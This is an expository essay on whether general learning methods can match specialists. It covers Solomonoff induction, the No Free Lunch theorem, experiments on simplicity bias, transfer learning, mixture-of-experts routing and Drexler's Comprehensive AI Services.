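Here U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and |p| is the length of program p in bits. The sum covers every program whose output begins with x. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, describes P(x) as the probability that the computer's output will start with x if coin flips determine its program. The symbol a then follows x with probability P(xa)/P(x).

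For example, suppose the data so far are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them. A 10-bit program repeats 01 for ever, and a 25-bit program prints these ten symbols followed by 1s. The first program has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 times the weight of the second, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is about 0.99997.

Solomonoff's method has a strong guarantee if one measures errors by log loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the symbol that then occurred loses log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit for q = 1/2 and 2 bits for q = 1/4. Solomonoff's predictor is in effect a weighted average ξ of other predictors, including every computable one. If a predictor ν has weight w, then ξ(x) is at least w × ν(x), because the other terms in the average cannot be negative. Taking logarithms gives

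$$\log_2\frac{1}{\xi(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

The left side is the extra loss from using ξ instead of ν on the whole string. The right side is roughly the length of ν's program, which doesn't depend on the string's length. If ν's program has 1,000 bits and the string has a million symbols, the extra loss averages at most about 0.001 bits per symbol. The guarantee is compatible with Wolpert's theorem because it only limits loss relative to ν. Solomonoff's method still does badly on a random string, as does nearly every other method.

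Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence likewise gives more weight to environments with lower Kolmogorov complexity when it adds up an agent's expected rewards. If it instead gave equal weight to every possible environment of some fixed length, all agents would get the same score, as Wolpert's learners do.

### Objections to Solomonoff induction

No program can compute Solomonoff's prior. Adding up the weights exactly would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no program can determine this in general because the halting problem is undecidable.

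The prior also depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. An interpreter can translate between two such machines, so a string's complexity differs between them by at most the length of an interpreter. But even a 100-bit interpreter can change a string's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that the choice of machine can give the prior any distribution over strings of a given length. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland acknowledge this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026).

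Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. Someone could design a universal computer on which a one-bit program describes chess, giving chess a weight of 1/2. Deep Blue, which scores badly when the measure uses an ordinary computer, could then score nearly 1/2 on a scale that cannot go above 1.

Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that the approach fails to provide a universal predictor. Such a predictor should eventually learn every computable pattern and be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no method can satisfy both conditions. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always adding a symbol that the predictor considers at most 50% likely. This sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor, but the predictor never learns it.

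Solomonoff's predictor avoids this result only because it is incomputable, which also means that people cannot use it. It was attractive because it predicts nearly as well as any method they could use. Sterkenburg also doubts that it provides a foundation for Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations) or serves as a theoretical ideal for machine learning.

Defenders answer the two weaknesses separately. Priors based on different reference machines lead to the same predictions as data accumulate, and programs can approximate the prior. The philosopher Sven Neth objected in 2023 that these answers conflict, because computable approximations do not always converge with one another.

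These objections count against the claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction. They matter less to an engineer, who only needs a computable bias towards simplicity that works on the problems people actually have.

### Simplicity in real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argued in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) that real problems mostly have low complexity and that neural networks favour simple solutions, so one kind of network can suit many problems.

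To test the first claim, they used trained networks to compress the labels in real datasets. If the network gives a label probability q, storing that label takes about log₂(1/q) bits. With ten equally common classes, a label takes about 3.3 bits without the network, but only 0.15 bits if the network gives it a probability of 90%. The total also has to include the compressed network and the code for unpacking everything, which came to about 2.5 kilobytes.

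Goldblum and colleagues tried this on tables of data from many domains and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. For most of the tables, the total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels, and the photograph labels also compressed well. Random labels can almost never be compressed this much, so these datasets are not typical of the problems in Wolpert's average.

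The inputs have structure too. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after the researchers shuffled the data at random. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. Structure in the inputs is less relevant to the theorem, which allows them to have any structure and assumes only that the labels have none.

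People tend to collect and publish datasets they expect to contain something learnable, so these results may exaggerate how orderly the world is. But this selection is reasonable for judging breadth, which concerns the tasks people do or value.

### An image network reads tables

The second claim was that neural networks share this preference for simplicity, even outside the domains they were designed for. Convolutional networks have a strong bias towards images, because they detect the same local patterns everywhere in a picture. Goldblum and colleagues gave such a network tables of data on subjects like airline delays and ad clicks. They turned each row into a picture by making every feature a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no particular connection.

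The network still learned to predict the labels well. To explain this, the researchers used a bound on how much worse a trained network can do on new cases than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

K is the length in bits of the compressed network, and n is the number of training examples. At 95% confidence, the added term is about 5 percentage points for an 8,000-bit network trained on a million examples, and about 17 points with 100,000 examples.

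Goldblum and colleagues found that this bound accounted for most of the network's success on the tables. Although its architecture was poorly suited to them, the network had found solutions short enough to carry over to new cases. The experiment shows that a bias built for one domain can still be useful in others, though it does not show that an image network is as good for tables as a method designed for them.

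### Language models and simple sequences

To test language models, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas of different lengths. The formulas combined the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They then measured the probability that several versions of GPT-3 assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the formula became longer, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior. The bias towards simple sequences was stronger in the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, than in the smaller ones.

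GPT-3 could have acquired this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters. They measured the complexity of a binary sequence by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The networks generated simple sequences ten symbols long more often than chance would.

With 100 symbols, however, random parameters had very little effect. Sequences chosen uniformly at random had an average complexity of 98.36. For three sizes of untrained GPT-2, the averages were between 97.99 and 98.00, and for the trained versions they were 60.81, 48.41 and 46.34. The researchers generated 100,000 sequences from each source, enough to show that the difference of 0.36 between random sequences and untrained models was not due to chance, but nearly all of the preference came from training. The result is good evidence that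 trained language models favour repetition, and weaker evidence that the architecture alone supplies a useful general bias.

### One learner for small and large datasets

Engineers usually choose a small, restrictive model when they have little data and a flexible one when they have a lot. Goldblum and colleagues tried to avoid this choice by combining two image classifiers, the small convolutional network GoogLeNet and the larger, more flexible ViT-B/16. The combined classifier used a weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty that grew with ViT's weight. It therefore relied on GoogLeNet unless using ViT improved the fit to the training data enough to outweigh the penalty.

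The two CIFAR collections have 50,000 training images each, and ImageNet has over a million. Each figure is the percentage of test images that a classifier labelled correctly:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0 | 48.1 | 81.1 |
| GoogLeNet with ViT-B/16 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 81.1 |
| Swin-B | 74.7 | 64.2 | 83.6 |
| GoogLeNet with Swin-B | 93.8 | 75.4 | 83.2 |

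The combinations matched or nearly matched the better of their two parts in every case but one, where adding ViT lowered the CIFAR-100 score by about 3 points. In a simpler experiment, the researchers fitted curves with a single high-degree polynomial and a penalty on its higher powers. This penalised polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce and at least as well as a high-degree one when data were plentiful.

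The table shows that one learner can cope with different amounts of data, but it covers only one domain because all the classifiers were sorting photographs. To handle different domains, Goldblum and colleagues proposed choosing among many models automatically. They calculated that if an engineer compared 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's error on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error, with a probability above 99%. This makes automatic selection reliable, but it helps only if at least one model suits the problem.

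### Learning from past problems

Goldblum and colleagues justify a bias towards simplicity by its success so far. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland agree that it has succeeded, but object that inferring future success from past success also requires a bias.

Suppose a learner has seen the full answers to 100 problems like the one about oatmeal, and in every case exactly the hot bowls were tasty. Each answer is one of 256 possible labellings. If every sequence of 101 answers is equally likely, all 256 labellings are still equally likely for the next problem, so the first 100 answers give the learner no reason to expect the same pattern again. Ebtekar and colleagues call this result Meta-No Free Lunch. It is Wolpert's theorem applied to whole problems instead of individual bowls.

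Evolution faces the same difficulty. In their toy model, each creature in an infinite population computes some function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures are given one number x, and only those that answer x survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors give the right answers for these numbers. But if the original population contained every possible function equally often, only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer to a new number on the fourth day, which is no better than chance.

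Statistical learning theory does not supply the missing bias either. Under the theory, a learner should choose from a small set of hypotheses, because a large set is likely to contain some that fit the data by accident. But f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders after division by 19, both fit the three observations, and they predict different values for x = 0, namely 0 and 9. The first is one of 361 straight lines, and the second is one of 361 cubics that begin with x³ − 4x². Because the two sets are the same size, the theory gives no reason to prefer the lines, so that preference has to come from somewhere else.

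### A bias towards accessible information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring accessible methods, which a short program can produce from information the learner already has. They call this information the learner's vantage point. For example, to produce *Hamlet*, someone who has never read it would need the whole text, or a compressed file and a program to unpack it. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, so the play is much more accessible to them.

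They build this idea into Solomonoff induction by letting programs look up anything at the vantage point. This gives a reason for choosing a particular reference machine, since the right one for a learner reflects the computers, languages and data it has. Evolution can likewise start with some functions more common than others in the first population, because simple molecular mechanisms form more easily than complicated ones.

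Their main result is a bound on regret, which is how much their method's log loss exceeds a rival's. Apart from a small constant, the regret is at most the information about the data that the rival's program contains and the vantage point lacks. A rival with tomorrow's lottery numbers in its code can do much better. But Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can be expected to create such information, even with random numbers. They conclude that no method people could realistically devise from the same vantage point would do much better than theirs.

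In this theory, a specialist's advantage is information about its domain. Ordinary Solomonoff induction may do much worse than a specialist that has this information, but the gap shrinks if the general method can look up the same facts.

The bound has important limits:

- The method is incomputable, and it ignores time and memory. A real system may be unable to find a pattern that an unlimited one would find.
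- The bound covers log loss, which lets a predictor hedge by giving probabilities. If the predictor must commit to 0 or 1 each time, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which it is always wrong, while always answering 0 or always answering 1 would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such sequences unnatural and leave a more general bound to future work.
- The guarantee is only relative to other methods. In a world without patterns, the method would fail along with all the others.

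The relative guarantee is a sensible response to Meta-No Free Lunch because it does not assume that the future will resemble the past. But Sterkenburg's objection still applies. Ebtekar and colleagues dismiss rival methods that nobody could use, although nobody could use their own method either. The guarantee would matter in practice only for systems that come close to that method.

They offer what they call preliminary evidence that current AI systems roughly do this. They first reject a popular explanation of why neural networks work, that a large enough network can approximate any function. A plain histogram can also approximate any function, so this ability does not explain why networks do well on new cases.

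In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a more relevant result about wide networks. A wide network with random parameters is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks are related to short programs but not identical to them. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether this bias extends to short programs generally and what it implies for how engineers train networks in practice.

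In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to imitate Solomonoff induction directly, using data from random programs that ran for a limited time. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data cannot fully explain even these networks' success on new inputs, since many functions fit the same data. They infer that the networks must have had a suitable bias before training. This reasoning does not show that the bias is close to Solomonoff's. A preference for smooth functions or for repetition might be enough on the problems tested so far.

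### Does No Free Lunch favour specialists?

The 2008 survey *Statistical Learning Theory* illustrates the theorem with a curve showing a general-purpose classifier's performance across all possible problems. The area under the curve is the same for every classifier, which can suggest that a general learner must lose as much in quality as it gains in breadth.

But nearly all of these problems have no pattern worth finding. A learner can do well on every problem with a clear pattern, and its average accuracy on the others will then be only very slightly below chance. If one problem in 500,000 has a clear pattern, perfect accuracy on those problems lowers the average accuracy on the rest by only about one part in a million. This loss doesn't matter in practice, because nobody needs to predict random labels.

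The theorem also applies within a narrow domain. A learner that specialises in oatmeal still gets 1.5 out of 3 on average if all 256 labellings are equally likely. A specialist does better in practice because it assumes, for instance, that temperature matters more than colour, so it needs a suitable bias just as a general learner does.

A general learner can predict less accurately than a specialist, but the bound on log loss limits the difference. Suppose a general learner averages the predictions of 1,024 specialists, weighting them equally at the start. Its total loss is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than that of the best specialist for a given problem. It would lose the same amount by giving a probability of 1/2 to ten yes-or-no outcomes that the specialist predicted with certainty. An extra loss of 10 bits could be serious for a doctor with records of only 20 patients, but it is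 negligible over a million records. The general learner also needs more computing time, like a planner that tries many methods in turn.

The No Free Lunch theorem therefore rules out a learner that does better than chance without any bias. Putnam's argument is stronger evidence against universal generality, because it considers only computable patterns and shows that every computable predictor fails to learn some of them. It even limits general learning capacity in the strict sense. The program that searches through all programs can stop once a solution passes a test, but no test of a predictor is final, since the next symbol may always prove it wrong.

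Neither result rules out a broadly capable learner. The sequences in Putnam's argument are built by running a predictor and choosing the opposite of each prediction, and few tasks that people care about are built that way. One bias could suit most of the problems that arise in practice, and an engineer could improve it by giving the learner more information about the world. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments support this possibility for tables, photographs and simple sequences, but they cannot establish it for untried problems.

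## How one general learning method serves many specialised systems, 2012 to 2026

If one inductive bias suits many practical problems, engineers can reuse a learning method without building a single system that does everything. They can apply it to X-rays in one project and to chess in another, and get two narrow systems. Many researchers think AI should be general in this way, with a general learning method producing specialised systems.

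This division is less familiar in people because they keep learning while they work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) points out that a child counts as intelligent for learning well, and an expert for performing well. In AI, learning and performance are easy to separate. Developers can train a system, freeze it and copy it to a million machines, and none of the copies needs to learn anything more.

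### Shared image features

Before 2012, most programs for recognising images relied on features that people had designed. A popular method from 2005, for example, described each small patch of a picture by the directions of the edges in it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and it learned its own features.

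These features were also useful for other tasks. In 2014 Ali Sharif Razavian and colleagues took a network that had learned to sort ImageNet photographs, removed its last layer and left the rest unchanged, so that it turned each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. For each new task, such as identifying birds or flowers, they trained a simple classifier on these lists. The classifiers often matched or beat systems that people had designed for that task. A classifier for 200 species of bird needs about 800,000 new settings, compared with about 60 million in the network of 2012.

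In the same year, Jason Yosinski and colleagues found that a network's early layers transfer better than its later ones, and that transfer becomes less useful as the original and new tasks become less alike. Early layers detect things like edges and patches of colour, which occur in almost any photograph.

The architecture has since become more general too. Goldblum and colleagues describe how convolutional and recurrent networks replaced hand-designed methods for images and text, and how transformers, which most language models use, can now handle both kinds of data.

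### One algorithm, three networks

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a particularly clear case of a general method with narrow products. Its network takes a position in a game and returns a probability p for each possible move and a value v between −1 and 1, which estimates the result. Training goes like this:

1. The network starts with random settings, so it plays badly.
2. Before each move, the program explores 800 continuations, guided by the network's estimates. This search usually favours better moves than the network would by itself.
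3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and records the result z as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
4. Training changes the network so that p gets closer to the search's preferences π, and v gets closer to z.
5. The improved network plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

Apart from a small penalty on large settings, the error that training reduces is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

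Nothing in this formula refers to a particular game. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. The chess version trained for nine hours and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. It could not play Go, because its input and its list of moves were designed for chess.

People still had to give AlphaZero the rules and a way of encoding the board. It also needed a perfect simulator, because its chess network learned from about 44 million games. A household robot cannot practise a task that many times in a real kitchen. AlphaZero is therefore good evidence that one method can produce experts in different board games, but weaker evidence about tasks that a computer cannot simulate quickly and accurately.

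### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. Researchers who build in their own knowledge of a domain get better results at first. But their systems stop improving, and methods based on search or learning overtake them as computation gets cheaper.

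Sutton gives four examples. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded about 20 years later by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their features replaced methods that relied on hand-designed features. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

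The examples do not all support such a sharp division. Deep Blue's scoring function contained a lot of human chess knowledge, and Sutton acknowledges that vision networks kept convolution, which is an assumption about images. All four examples also come from fields where data or simulated experience became plentiful. Someone with records of 20 patients may still do better with a doctor's knowledge than with a larger network. However, the lesson has a strong record as a prediction about fields where both data and computation are growing.

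### Domain knowledge and domain concentration

Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's Bitter Lesson while arguing for specialisation. These positions are compatible because Sutton argues against building domain knowledge into a system by hand, not against concentrating its training and capacity on one domain. AlphaZero had far less built-in knowledge of chess than Deep Blue, but its chess network was just as concentrated on chess.

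DeepMind's protein models show the same difference. AlphaFold 2, published in 2021, had components designed around the geometry of proteins. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, replaced some of them with a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and gradually removes the noise. Diffusion is a general technique that can also generate pictures, but AlphaFold 3 still learned from molecular structures.

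Specialising could remain useful as computers improve because developers' budgets will still be limited. If only 1% of a general model's training concerns proteins, a specialised model with the same budget can be trained on proteins 100 times as much. This advantage can disappear if extra training on proteins no longer helps, or if the other 99% of the general model's training also improves its predictions about proteins. AlphaFold 3 covered a broader domain than its predecessor, adding DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it predicted many interactions between molecules better than specialised tools did. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment how wide a domain a model should cover.

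### From a general model to a specialist

Since about 2018, developers have mostly built specialised language systems by starting with a broad model. They create the broad model through self-supervised pretraining, in which the correct answers come from the data themselves. Given "the robot put the cup on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Gradient descent then slightly raises the probability of "table", the actual next word, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, so the same procedure works for law, cookery and computer code. Goldfeder and colleagues favour self-supervised learning because it suits any data with internal structure.

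Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples from one task, such as contracts with the risky clauses marked. The model has already learned the language, so it needs far fewer examples than a new network would. But changing all its settings takes a lot of computation, and it can damage abilities that the new examples do not use.

Edward Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It leaves a table of settings W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

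$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes the adapter. A company can keep one copy of the general model and attach one adapter for contracts and another for medical reports. But Dan Biderman and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained with such adapters usually learned programming and mathematics less well than fully fine-tuned models, although they forgot less of their earlier training.

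Distillation transfers abilities from a large model, the teacher, to a small one, the student. In the version that Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. For a photograph of a husky, the teacher might give 90% to "dog", 9% to "wolf" and almost nothing to "car". The student learns from this that huskies look like wolves, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

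Another version trains the student on the teacher's written answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model, to train students with as few as 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical settings of a network). This worked better for a student with 32 billion parameters than training it directly by trial and error. A large general model can therefore be worth building even if most users run only its small, specialised students.

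Tool use leaves the model's settings alone and gives it access to other programs:

1. Developers describe the available tools to the model, such as a calculator or a protein predictor.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of a tool and its input.
3. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's text.
4. The model continues from there, and may request another tool.

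A language model can, for instance, call AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape instead of predicting it itself. The combined system can do what a specialised system can, provided that the model calls the tool when needed and uses the result correctly.

### Negative transfer

Training on several tasks can improve performance on each of them, but it can also cause negative transfer, where training on some tasks worsens performance on another. For example, a tiny network with only two settings might learn both translation and arithmetic. The gradient for each task is the direction in which small changes to the settings improve performance fastest. If the gradient is (3, 1) for translation and (−2, 1) for arithmetic, slightly increasing the first setting improves translation but worsens arithmetic.

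For a small step, progress on a task is approximately the inner product of the step and the task's gradient. Training on translation alone gives 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10 units of progress on that task. Training on both tasks uses the average gradient, (0.5, 1), which gives 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.5 units on translation and −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 0 on arithmetic.

| Step | Progress on translation | Progress on arithmetic |
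|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), for translation alone | 10 | −5 |
| (−2, 1), for arithmetic alone | −5 | 5 |
| (0.5, 1), the average | 2.5 | 0 |
| (0.25, 1.75), the average after removing conflicts | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Part of this loss comes from dividing the training steps between the two tasks. If a developer trained two separate networks and gave each half of the steps, the average progress per step would be 5 on translation and 2.5 on arithmetic. Sharing one network reduces progress by a further 2.5 units on each task, because the gradients point in partly opposite directions.

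The table's last row uses a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020. It removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other, then averages what is left. Arithmetic improves a little, and translation does no worse than before.

If the gradient for arithmetic were (2, 1) instead, the tasks would help each other. The average step would be (2.5, 1), which would give 8.5 units of progress on translation and 6 on arithmetic. Training on arithmetic alone would improve arithmetic by only 5 units.

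Both effects occur in real models. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to the training data at first helped languages with little text of their own. But when they trained a model of the same size on 100 languages instead of 7, its average accuracy on a test of sentence understanding fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. A larger model recovered some of the loss. Goldfeder and colleagues treat negative transfer as a reason to expect specialists to win, but they rely on a survey of earlier work rather than their own measurements. Conneau's results suggest that negative transfer depends heavily on model size and on how closely related the tasks are.

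### Mixture-of-experts routing

One way to reduce interference is to use different settings for different inputs. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, the output of the layer is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x), \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j \in T(x)} e^{s_j(x)}}$$

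Here sᵢ(x) is the router's score for expert i, T(x) is the set of experts with the highest scores, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router selects the top two. Their weights are then about 0.73 and 0.27, and the other two do no computation. The experts and the router learn together, so nobody has to decide in advance what each expert is for.

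Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them, or about 6.1%, for each token. Processing a token therefore takes roughly as much computation as it would in an ordinary model with 41 billion parameters. The computer still has to store all 675 billion, because the next token may need different parameters.

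Goldfeder and colleagues count this routing as internal specialisation and interpret it as an admission that shared settings have limits. They add that a system for folding both proteins and laundry would probably need such specialisation to match a dedicated protein system. Drexler made a similar argument from a 2017 translation model by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, in which a router chose among thousands of experts. The experts came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning, although no one had assigned these roles.

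### Do the experts divide by subject?

The experts in Mistral AI's Mixtral model show little sign of specialising by subject. Each layer has eight experts, and a router selects two for each token. In 2024, Albert Jiang and colleagues compared the router's choices for several kinds of text and found almost the same distribution for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy. Only a set of artificial mathematics problems differed slightly. The choices followed syntax more than subject. For instance, the spaces that indent computer code often went to the same experts.

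In the same year, Fuzhao Xue and colleagues found that routing in their OpenMoE models depended mostly on the token itself and little on its context. A word like "cell" would therefore tend to go to the same experts in a biology textbook as in a story about a prison.

In other models, the experts specialise more by subject. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. They found that it used certain experts for scientific papers and computer code much more than chance would predict. Researchers at DeepSeek found that a model used a small group of experts heavily for a single task, and that fine-tuning only those experts gave results close to fine-tuning the whole model.

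The training procedure may explain part of the difference. A router tends to send too much text to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. A Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba pointed out in 2025 that applying this penalty to a few documents at a time forces the router to spread even a purely medical document about equally across all the experts. When the team balanced use over a much larger and more varied batch, the experts specialised more by subject and the model performed better.

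The evidence supports a limited version of the claim. Experts specialise, sometimes by subject, but often by features of the text that occur in every subject. The router also selects experts again at every layer, so even a model whose experts divide by subject does not contain a separate medical model that someone could extract. A model can also be broad without routing. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with up to 405 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token. Routing reduces the computation needed to run a large model, which is sufficient reason to use it whether or not shared parameters cause much interference.

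### Services instead of a single agent

Some researchers want to put the specialists in separate systems. Drexler calls his version Comprehensive AI Services, where a service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a text or designing a part. In this model, general intelligence is the ability to develop new services as people need them. Other AI services can do the developing, so this ability does not have to belong to any one machine. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

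Drexler thinks of the services as tiles that cover a space of tasks, with similar tasks close together. A program could represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, and choose the service most similar to the task. For example, a task at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 to a translation service at (1, 0), and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 to a contract service at (0.6, 0.8), so the program would choose the contract service. Real lists would have hundreds of numbers, but Drexler cites a method that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million items in milliseconds.

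If no existing service covers a task, a slower service trains a new specialist for it. If that fails, a still slower research service looks for a better architecture or training method. The system as a whole can therefore learn even if each service it offers is fixed.

Drexler doubted that one system could generalise across the full range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean. Language models have since weakened this part of his case, because a single model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. His account of how developers divide work has held up better, since they often adapt these models to particular tasks by fine-tuning them or giving them written instructions.

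### Societies of small models

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a society of small language models, each expert in one domain. They argue that ever larger general models use too much energy and reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, which already have precise formal structures. For other fields, they would build a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "drug A treats disease B", and use it to generate training problems. A problem built from several linked facts takes several steps to solve.

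A question about treating a patient with diabetes and kidney disease would go through four stages:

1. A small model with broad training, the orchestrator, works out what the user wants and asks for any missing details.
2. It divides the question among specialists in diabetes, kidney disease and drugs, and decides on their order. The drug specialist, for instance, may need to know how well the kidneys work before it can check a dose.
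3. The specialists exchange findings and question one another.
4. A final stage combines the answers and checks them against clinical guidelines and known drug conflicts. If doubts remain, it refers the case to a person.

Developers could add a specialised model for a rare disease or update the one for drugs without retraining the others. Only the relevant models would run, and some could run on a phone.

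The main evidence for the specialists comes from medicine. Researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on more than 24,000 problems from a medical knowledge graph. Belova and colleagues report that it did better than larger general models on 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. Some of that team had worked on the model, so independent tests would carry more weight. The result also concerns only one specialist, and does not show that a society of them would work. The specialist also benefited from broad training, because it started as a pretrained language model.

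In 2025 Peter Belcak and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, made a more modest case for small models in agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Much of an agent's work is repetitive, such as extracting a date or filling in a form. A developer can record the requests an agent sends to a large model, group similar ones, and fine-tune a small model for each group. Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of these requests in three existing agents. They would keep a large model for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning. They did not rebuild the agents to test their estimates, but the economic argument only requires that many requests be routine.

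### Does a team of specialists need a generalist?

All these designs need something to divide up the work, which critics say may be the hardest part. To send the diabetes question to a drug specialist, the orchestrator must recognise that kidney disease can change the safe dose. This is the relevance problem again, since facts from any field may bear on the question. Errors also accumulate. If a task needs five routing decisions and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 77% of the time. On this view, an orchestrator that could handle any task would have to be generally intelligent, and the specialists would be little more than its tools.

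Drexler replies that coordinating work takes different knowledge from doing it. The manager of a chemical company has to know when to consult a chemist, an engineer or an accountant, but does not need to be able to do their jobs. The manager needs only a small part of the information that a chemist uses every day, most of which stays within chemistry.

This reply is convincing about depth, because an orchestrator can be worse than every specialist at the specialist's own task, but it is less convincing about breadth. A manager who has never heard of drug interactions will not think to ask about them. Human companies work partly because their specialists share a general education and can notice problems outside their own field. Belova and colleagues partly accept this point by giving their orchestrator broad training and letting specialists consult one another. A specialist in kidney disease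 could then ask about dosage even if the orchestrator missed it.

A team of specialists therefore seems to need some breadth, either from a component with wide but possibly shallow knowledge or from specialists whose knowledge overlaps. That is a weaker requirement than a single system that excels at everything. Drexler regards a well-integrated and extensible set of services as a form of general artificial intelligence, and mainly rejects the assumption that it would have to act as a single agent.

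## Specialists and generalists compared on the same tasks, 2018 to 2026

Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than a protein specialist, unless it specialises internally. They also predict that such a system is very unlikely to outperform either a protein specialist or a laundry specialist at the specialist's own task.

The second prediction is easier to test than the first, whose exception could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample. Someone could always say that a successful general model must have specialised internally. To test that claim, researchers would need to identify the specialised part independently, for example by disabling it and checking whether only protein predictions get worse.

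### What a fair comparison holds equal

A general model can beat a specialist for reasons unrelated to breadth. It may be two years newer, or its developers may have used far more computation to train it. Suppose a specialist's training takes 10²² operations, all on proteins, and a general model's takes 10²⁵, of which 1% are on proteins. The general model gets 10²³ operations of protein training, ten times as much as the specialist. It could beat the specialist even if its other training didn't improve its protein predictions, or made them slightly worse.

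What to hold equal when comparing a specialist with a generalist depends on the question. Giving both the same total budget tests whether concentrating on one domain is the better use of it, while giving both the same amount of protein training tests whether training on other things helps or causes negative transfer. The data should also match, and neither system should have seen the test answers.

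The amount of computation at test time also affects results. A program that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has about a 39% chance of submitting a correct solution if it can submit 50 attempts, and is almost certain to if it can submit 10,000. Few published comparisons hold training computation, data, date and test-time budget equal, so most of the results below are only partial evidence about specialisation.

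### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence is a good test of specialisation because researchers have measured progress on it in the same way since 1994. Every two years, the organisers of a competition called CASP release the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Entrants typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

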